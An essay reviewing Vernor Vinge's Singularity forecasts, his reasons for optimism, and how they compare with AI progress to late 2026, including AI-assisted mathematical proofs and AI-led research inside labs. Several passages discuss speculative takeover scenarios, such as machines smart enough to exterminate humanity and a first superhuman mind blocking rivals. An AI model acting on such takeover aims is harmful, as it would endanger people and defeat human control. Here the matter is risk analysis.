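The numbers are only illustrative, but Vinge had said that his original routes all depended on hardware. Having several routes is more useful against problems other than hardware. Brooks had suggested that computation might be the wrong way to describe what the brain does. Vinge replied that being profoundly wrong about the nature of thought could stop everything, but that the relevant research was much broader than formal computation. Intelligence amplification, for example, starts with a working human brain.

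### From the rise of humankind to the Cambrian explosion

For years Vinge compared the Singularity to the rise of humans among the animals, which the animals could not have understood. He also used the comparison to argue that a hard takeoff was plausible. In a March 2008 interview, published after his death in *Remembering Vernor Vinge* (Orban, 2024), Vinge illustrated the speed argument from his 1993 essay with prehistoric humans, who learned new ways to hunt far faster than natural selection could have produced them. He also recalled that the Slammer computer worm had taken about 20 minutes to spread to nearly every machine it could reach.

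Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge's Latest Ideas About the Singularity in IEEE Spectrum* quotes Vinge's description of how a hard takeoff might begin. A research group tries variations of its theory until an experiment works, and the result transforms the world within hours. Vinge acknowledged that most of his friends who discussed the Singularity thought anything that fast was terribly unlikely. The worm is weak support for such a fast takeoff, since it copied a finished program and didn't have to discover anything.

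In 2010 he said that the Cambrian explosion, when a great variety of complex life forms appeared about half a billion years ago, might be a better comparison than the rise of humans. He still considered the rise of humans the most recent event like the Singularity, but he had begun to ask what would happen if most or all of the routes to superhuman intelligence succeeded. Several successful routes might produce many different kinds of mind, rather than putting one species on top as the rise of humans did. The Cambrian explosion took millions of years, and he thought the coming era could bring as much variety in decades.

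The new comparison fits his list of routes better, but it doesn't show that the variety would last. Vinge saw this and asked whether the first movers, the first superhuman minds to appear, would block the others. He told Marshall that modern humans may be first movers who eliminated their competitors, apart from limited interbreeding.

### His reasons for optimism

One of Vinge's reasons for hope was that humans and their near-term enhancements are already here and could be the first movers. In 2012 he thought there was a good chance that humanity plus the Internet would become superhuman before anything else did. Because people can't resist tinkering with machines, he didn't expect this first mover to wipe the machines out, and he thought it could safely guide what came next. But its lead might not last. In the same talk he said that in cognition "biology doesn't have legs", and in 2010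 he had noted that the machine side of the partnership had much more room to grow. When an audience member asked how this group mind would reduce the other risks, he said he was tempted not to answer, because working that out was one reason people needed something as smart as a group mind.

Vinge also told Orban that almost all of the hundreds of millions of people online were "persons of goodwill", and that together they had more wisdom and intelligence than any small group of experts. Their advice would be valuable if the transition took years, but of little use in a hard takeoff lasting 100 hours, because people need time to notice a problem, discuss it and agree on what to do.

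Intelligence amplification was attractive for a similar reason, since people would get smarter along with their machines. But Vinge warned in 2010 that abrupt, extreme amplification would not be especially safe, because "we humans are naturally bloody-minded". He had raised the same worry in 1993. His friend Mike Gannis shared it, and joked that there was only one person he would trust to become a god first, then patted himself on the chest. Vinge acknowledged the danger and suggested encouraging public research, so that secret military projects wouldn't be the only ones, and sharing the benefits with as many people as possible.

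Vinge's most unusual argument was that machines would want to keep humans as a backup. Living things depend on one another, and he thought machines might always have some weaknesses that biological life lacks. Humans can function without massive connectivity, so they could survive a disaster that destroyed a civilization of machines. This gives machines a reason to keep some humans alive, but a few isolated colonies might serve just as well as billions of people living as they please.

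The machine would also have to be wise enough to see the point. After the 2007 talk, the host asked how long the dangerous period would last between machines becoming smart enough to exterminate humanity and becoming wise enough not to. "About four hours," Vinge said. His answer sounds like a joke, but he was conceding that such a period might exist, and four hours could be long enough for machines to exterminate humanity.

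In Gizmodo's *Vernor Vinge says that when the Singularity happens*, Vinge argued from history that people have learned through economics to trust strangers thousands of miles away, and said that the next step is friendship between species. He told Marshall that cooperation is most beneficial when the partners have different abilities, so he didn't expect the first mover to wipe out the rest this time.

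Economists would partly agree, because two parties can gain from trade even if one of them is better at everything. The stronger one saves time by leaving some work to the weaker. But this assumes that the stronger party can't take what it wants or build a cheaper replacement. The way humans have treated other species is not very reassuring. Vinge told Gizmodo that for a creature at the top of the food chain "we're actually pretty nice", but in his April 2005 talk he had listed our treatment of animals among his "nightmare analogies".

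### Whether he had become more optimistic

Some time after October 2011, Vinge told Marshall that his overall opinion was about the same and that he would change only some of the emphasis, by giving digital Gaia its own place on the list and mentioning unrelated disasters. Most of the record supports him. He still expected the Singularity by 2030 and still feared a hard takeoff, especially one that grew out of an arms race. In 2007 he told Reason that there were "no guarantees" the Singularity would be pleasant.

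His tone did become more optimistic. In 1993 he could not say that intelligence amplification was clearly safer than AI, and he answered his own question about how bad things could get with "pretty bad". In the interview with Marshall he called both amplification and the Internet route "very attractive", and said the Singularity would "probably be a very good thing for humanity". In 2018 he said the Singularity might be the only existential threat with a significant upside.

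He also argued that people mainly feared how soon the Singularity might come. If it were 1,000 years away, he told Reason, many people would welcome it as the result of centuries of human effort, and it was scary only because it might happen within 20 years. He may be right about people's feelings, but a nearer date is also more worrying for a practical reason, because it leaves less time to prepare.

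Vinge's more optimistic tone is hard to reconcile with his definition of the Singularity. He told Ottinger that the consequences of superhuman intelligence were "essentially unknowable", and if so, nobody can know that they will probably be good. His claims about the years before the Singularity, which he thought people could understand and influence, are easier to defend. Most of his reasons for hope depend on that period lasting long enough for people to act.

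## The forecast compared with AI progress up to December 2026

In early December 2026, Vinge's forecast window had about four years left. Some of his claims had come true or failed, and others were still open.

| Claim | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|
| No superhuman intelligence before 2005 | Correct |
| Superhuman intelligence itself by 2023 | Wrong |
| The means to create it by 2023 | Depends on what counts as the means |
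| Superhuman intelligence by the end of 2030 | Open |
| Machines that design better machines, faster and faster | AI does much of the work, but nobody has shown a runaway |
| Automation of higher and higher-level work | Under way in software and mathematics |
| Nobody can stop it | Open |

### The dates that have passed

Vinge was right that superhuman intelligence would not be created before 2005. This wasn't a trivial claim, because I. J. Good had thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not within the twentieth century. But Vinge also believed that superhuman intelligence would exist within thirty years of his essay, and it did not exist by the end of 2023.

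Vinge's more cautious claim was that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence by 2023. If someone creates it in 2029 by running the methods of 2023 on more chips, that claim will have been right. The evidence so far suggests that those methods will not be enough. Developers now train a model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text. In reinforcement learning, it attempts many problems, and the training strengthens whatever worked. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) compared two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, that predicted text about equally well after pretraining. GPT-4o had a capability score of 127 and o3 had 149, and much of the gain came from reinforcement learning.

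The o3 model is a "reasoning model", which works through a problem at length before answering. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found that reasoning models brought a one-off jump in performance and then improved two to three times as fast as other models. Reasoning models first appeared in 2024, so developers in 2023 lacked at least one method that later progress depended on. A defender of Vinge could reply that "means" refers to hardware and general know-how, but then nobody can test the claim until somebody creates superhuman intelligence.

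### Superhuman results in mathematics

The strongest evidence that Vinge may be right about 2030 comes from mathematics. In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a tight limit on how much the number of primes can differ from a simple estimate. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of this hypothesis that he had found with the company's AI model, Claude. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein, 2026) describes checking all 175,187 files with two independently written programs, which found no errors. Five days after the proof was announced, another team at Anthropic used Claude to rewrite it in about 76,000 lines.

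MoveTheNeedle.news' *AI-assisted proof of the Riemann hypothesis passes independent checks* (2026) reports that Alpöge guided the search from a simpler mathematical setting and credited Claude with a crucial suggestion late in the argument. Claude had worked with much less help in August. Anthropic's *Learning more about Claude's mathematical capabilities* (2026) describes how a staff member who was not a mathematician asked it to attempt the hypothesis. Its first 650 ideas failed. It then coordinated about 60 copies of itself for a day and a half, while the staff member mostly sent encouragement. Claude didn't prove the hypothesis, but it raised the known minimum proportion of cases that obey it from 41.6% to 67.2%.

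On 18 October, OpenAI's models also proved the local smoothing conjecture in every dimension, and OpenAI had a Lean version of the proof the next day. The conjecture, which Christopher Sogge proposed in 1991, implies that waves can focus extremely strongly only for a short time. *OpenAI 宣布斩获三项重大科学突破，涉及数学猜想、计算机算法及千禧年难题* (杨, 2026) reports that mathematicians had proved it in two dimensions in 2019. The AI's proof works by constructing a new auxiliary equation. It also settles two other famous problems, the Kakeya conjecture and Stein's restriction conjecture, in every dimension.

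These systems did things that generations of mathematicians had failed to do, though a person working without AI may also have proved the Riemann hypothesis. *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (Williams, 2026) reports that Alessandro Maria Masullo had privately shared a 900-page draft proof, written without AI, months before Alpöge's announcement. Mathematicians were still checking his draft in late November.

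Even a clearly superhuman result in mathematics wouldn't meet Vinge's definition, which requires superiority in every intellectual and creative respect. Claude's abilities were uneven within this one project. Romero (2026) reports in *AI Just Cracked the Hardest Problem in Mathematics. It Will Change Everything* that Alpöge's attempt at a readable version ran to more than 250,000 pages, and that he called it an "unreadable travesty of slop".

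Mathematics may also be a special case. Williams suggests that the intelligence needed to prove the Riemann hypothesis may not extend far beyond abstract fields such as mathematics and coding. A model could then solve the hardest problems in those fields and still struggle to plan a wedding. One possible reason is that a computer can check a proof or test a program more reliably than anything can grade a wedding plan, which makes it easier for reinforcement learning to reward the right answer in mathematics and coding.

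### AI's part in its own development

Vinge's forecast of what happens "shortly after" depends on machines designing better machines. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* attempts to measure how far this has gone in one company. Campbell (2026) reported in *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work* that Anthropic estimated Claude led about a quarter of the company's AI research and development.

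According to IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), Anthropic collected about 15,000 tasks from its internal records for July 2026. Claude analyzed how people and AI did them, and a separate Claude model rated AI's part on a scale from no involvement to full autonomy. Claude led 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February, but did none of the work fully autonomously. "Led" means roughly that Claude did most of a task from high-level instructions while people supervised.

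The rise is striking, but Claude rated its own role, and its share of the work doesn't measure how much it sped up progress. If the 26% took no time and the rest took as long as before, research would go only about 1.35 times as fast (1 ÷ 0.74). The real gain could be larger, because AI also helped with most of the remaining work, or smaller, if the tasks Claude led were the least important ones.

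METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, tried to measure the speed of progress at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes the eleven weeks of work, which included about fifteen staff interviews. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, though 1.3 or 3 times as fast would not have surprised it. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the speed-up. On those figures, AI would account for about 40% of all current progress (0.8 of every 2 units). METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) acknowledges that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders can't fully check these estimates.

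Another, less dramatic explanation is that Anthropic may have benefited later than OpenAI from the training method behind reasoning models. nostalgebraist (2024), in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a page of short posts that continued into 2026, points out that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, when reasoning models arrived, while Anthropic's doubled only in late 2025. This explanation fits the public scores well, but the scores don't show whether AI helped Anthropic apply the method. The writer Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, judged that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not by enough to speed up progress greatly.

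A second set of data comes from *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), which published OpenAI's record of pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text it has not seen. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyzed the figures for 13 models, all tested on the same sample of OpenAI's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, or 7.1 times as fast.

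This doesn't mean that the models' capabilities improved seven times as fast. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that two broad indexes of capability show no such break. METR tentatively attributes the mismatch to differences in how well models use a longer answer. AI also may not have caused the drop. gw argues in *gw's Shortform* (2026) that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary human research at once, with plenty of unused computing power. If so, the fast decline should slow once OpenAI has caught up.

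In a runaway process, progress would keep getting faster. The data from both companies look more like one straight line followed by a steeper one. This pattern could reflect the early part of a runaway process or a single useful invention. *When AI Builds AI*, a report from CSET, a policy research center at Georgetown University, warns that people may be unable to detect or rule out an intelligence explosion in advance.

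### Automation, software and the leading route

Vinge expected automation to move into higher and higher-level jobs. Globaia reports that the longest tasks AI can complete, as measured by METR, grew from 2 seconds in 2019 to roughly 17 hours in April 2026, though METR considers results above 16 hours less reliable. Claude took over most of the coding at Anthropic, and The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code* reports that human review of that code became the bottleneck. This matches Vinge's prediction that people would move up to the next level of work. He also expected true technological unemployment, which these figures can't confirm, because programmers who switch from writing code to reviewing it still have jobs.

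Vinge's best prediction may have been about software. In 2003 he had named unpredictable methods running on powerful hardware as the sign of success, and pretraining is very close to that. Pachocki writes that developers are mostly "harnessing" intelligence from a simple process that is hard to interpret, rather than designing it from scratch.

His half-joking law that software improves only with the logarithm of hardware power is harder to judge, because he admitted that he never said how to measure the effectiveness of software, and researchers still disagree about how to do so. The loss of OpenAI's models fell slowly and steadily for years while AI companies bought far more computing power, which looks like Vinge's law, but a small drop in loss may bring a large gain in ability, or none.

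By 2026, pure AI, which Vinge had described as "in eclipse" in 2009, was the leading route to superhuman intelligence. The Riemann proof also relied partly on intelligence amplification, because a skilled mathematician and a machine together succeeded where Claude had failed in August. Vinge would probably have liked that, since he recommended such teams in 1993. But the August result needed so little human guidance that humans may not remain useful in these teams for long.

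### Whether developers can slow down

In 2026, people inside the leading AI companies began to ask for ways to slow down. According to The Decoder, Anthropic argued that the world should have the option to slow or temporarily pause AI development. Like Vinge, it argued that a company that stops alone only changes who leads. Vinge had concluded from this that nobody could stop, but Anthropic concluded that companies in several countries need a way to stop together and check that the others have stopped.

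Pachocki proposed that companies adopt common limits based partly on loss, and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the idea and published Anthropic's figures. Kaplan also noted that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A limit on loss would therefore push companies to get more out of reinforcement learning, much as one would expect from Vinge's argument about competition.

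Anthropic's call for a way to pause together did not commit it to slowing down alone. AP (2026) reported METR's finding of a doubled pace at Anthropic in November, amid these calls for a slowdown. Based on Vinge's argument, one would expect this of a company whose rivals had not agreed to stop.

Vinge's claim would be disproved if the main developers made an agreement and kept it even when one of them could gain a lot by cheating. By early December 2026 they had only proposed such agreements, so his claim had been neither disproved nor seriously tested.

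### Whether the transition has begun

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2025), wrote in *The Gentle Singularity* that "we are past the event horizon; the takeoff has started". He expected AI to produce new insights in 2026, and the mathematical results support that prediction. Eliezer Yudkowsky is much more alarmed, and Williams quotes him calling the Riemann hypothesis the "obvious coal mine canary for dangerously advanced AI".

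Altman uses Vinge's event horizon metaphor differently. Vinge meant a point beyond which life can't be foreseen, but Altman predicted that in the 2030s people would still love their families, play games and swim in lakes. His account is closer to a soft takeoff, or to the accelerating-change meaning of "singularity", and it could be accurate even if the Singularity that Vinge defined had not begun.

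The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor (2025) defend the opposite view in *AI as Normal Technology*. They compare AI with electricity, which took decades to transform industry because factories had to reorganize around it. They distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it, and getting people and institutions to change how they work. On this view, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows what AI can do but is weak evidence of how soon it will transform a hospital or a court.

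Narayanan and Kapoor have a good point about diffusion, but it doesn't directly contradict Vinge, whose forecast concerns when superhuman intelligence arrives. It could arrive in a laboratory in 2029 and take decades to spread. Their deeper disagreement with Vinge is about whether AI can go far beyond human ability. They think people are already close to the limit of possible performance in some areas, because the world is unpredictable, and they predicted that AI would not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting.

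Forecasting contests between people and AI systems would test this view. The proofs in mathematics don't, because a proof doesn't depend on events that nobody can predict. If AI systems fail to do clearly better than trained forecasters over the next several years, Narayanan and Kapoor's case will look much stronger. If the systems do far better, it will be hard to maintain that people were near the limit of forecasting accuracy.

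### Vinge among other forecasters

In 2012, Armstrong and Sotala tested the joke that AI is always about 20 years away. They also tested some people's suspicion that forecasters predict AI will arrive just before their own deaths, so that they will live to benefit, but found no such pattern. Vinge doesn't fit the pattern well either, since he would have turned 86 in 2030.

In mathematics, more recent forecasters underestimated AI. Williams reports that superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records, gave only a 10% chance that anyone would solve another of the seven Millennium Prize problems by the end of 2026. The Riemann hypothesis is one of them. Prediction markets also gave it low odds, and the mathematician Terence Tao had speculated that an AI-assisted proof might come in 2050.

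These misjudgments make Vinge's date look somewhat more plausible, but they count as little more than one test because the same proof surprised all of these forecasters. Someone who was simply enthusiastic about AI would have made a more accurate forecast than they did.

A single correct forecast would be weak evidence that Vinge's method was sound. Suppose a forecaster with a sound method had a 60% chance of choosing the right window, and someone guessing had a 25% chance. If we initially thought Vinge was equally likely to be either, a correct forecast would raise the probability that his method was sound from 50% to only about 71%.

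Even that gives Vinge too much credit if we notice him because his forecast came true. If 95 people each picked a quarter of a century at random, about 24 of them would be right, and later readers would mostly remember those 24. We can judge his method better by his reasons than by his date. He was largely right about how people would have to build the software, but his date also required an estimate of the brain's computing power that he called "highly dubious".
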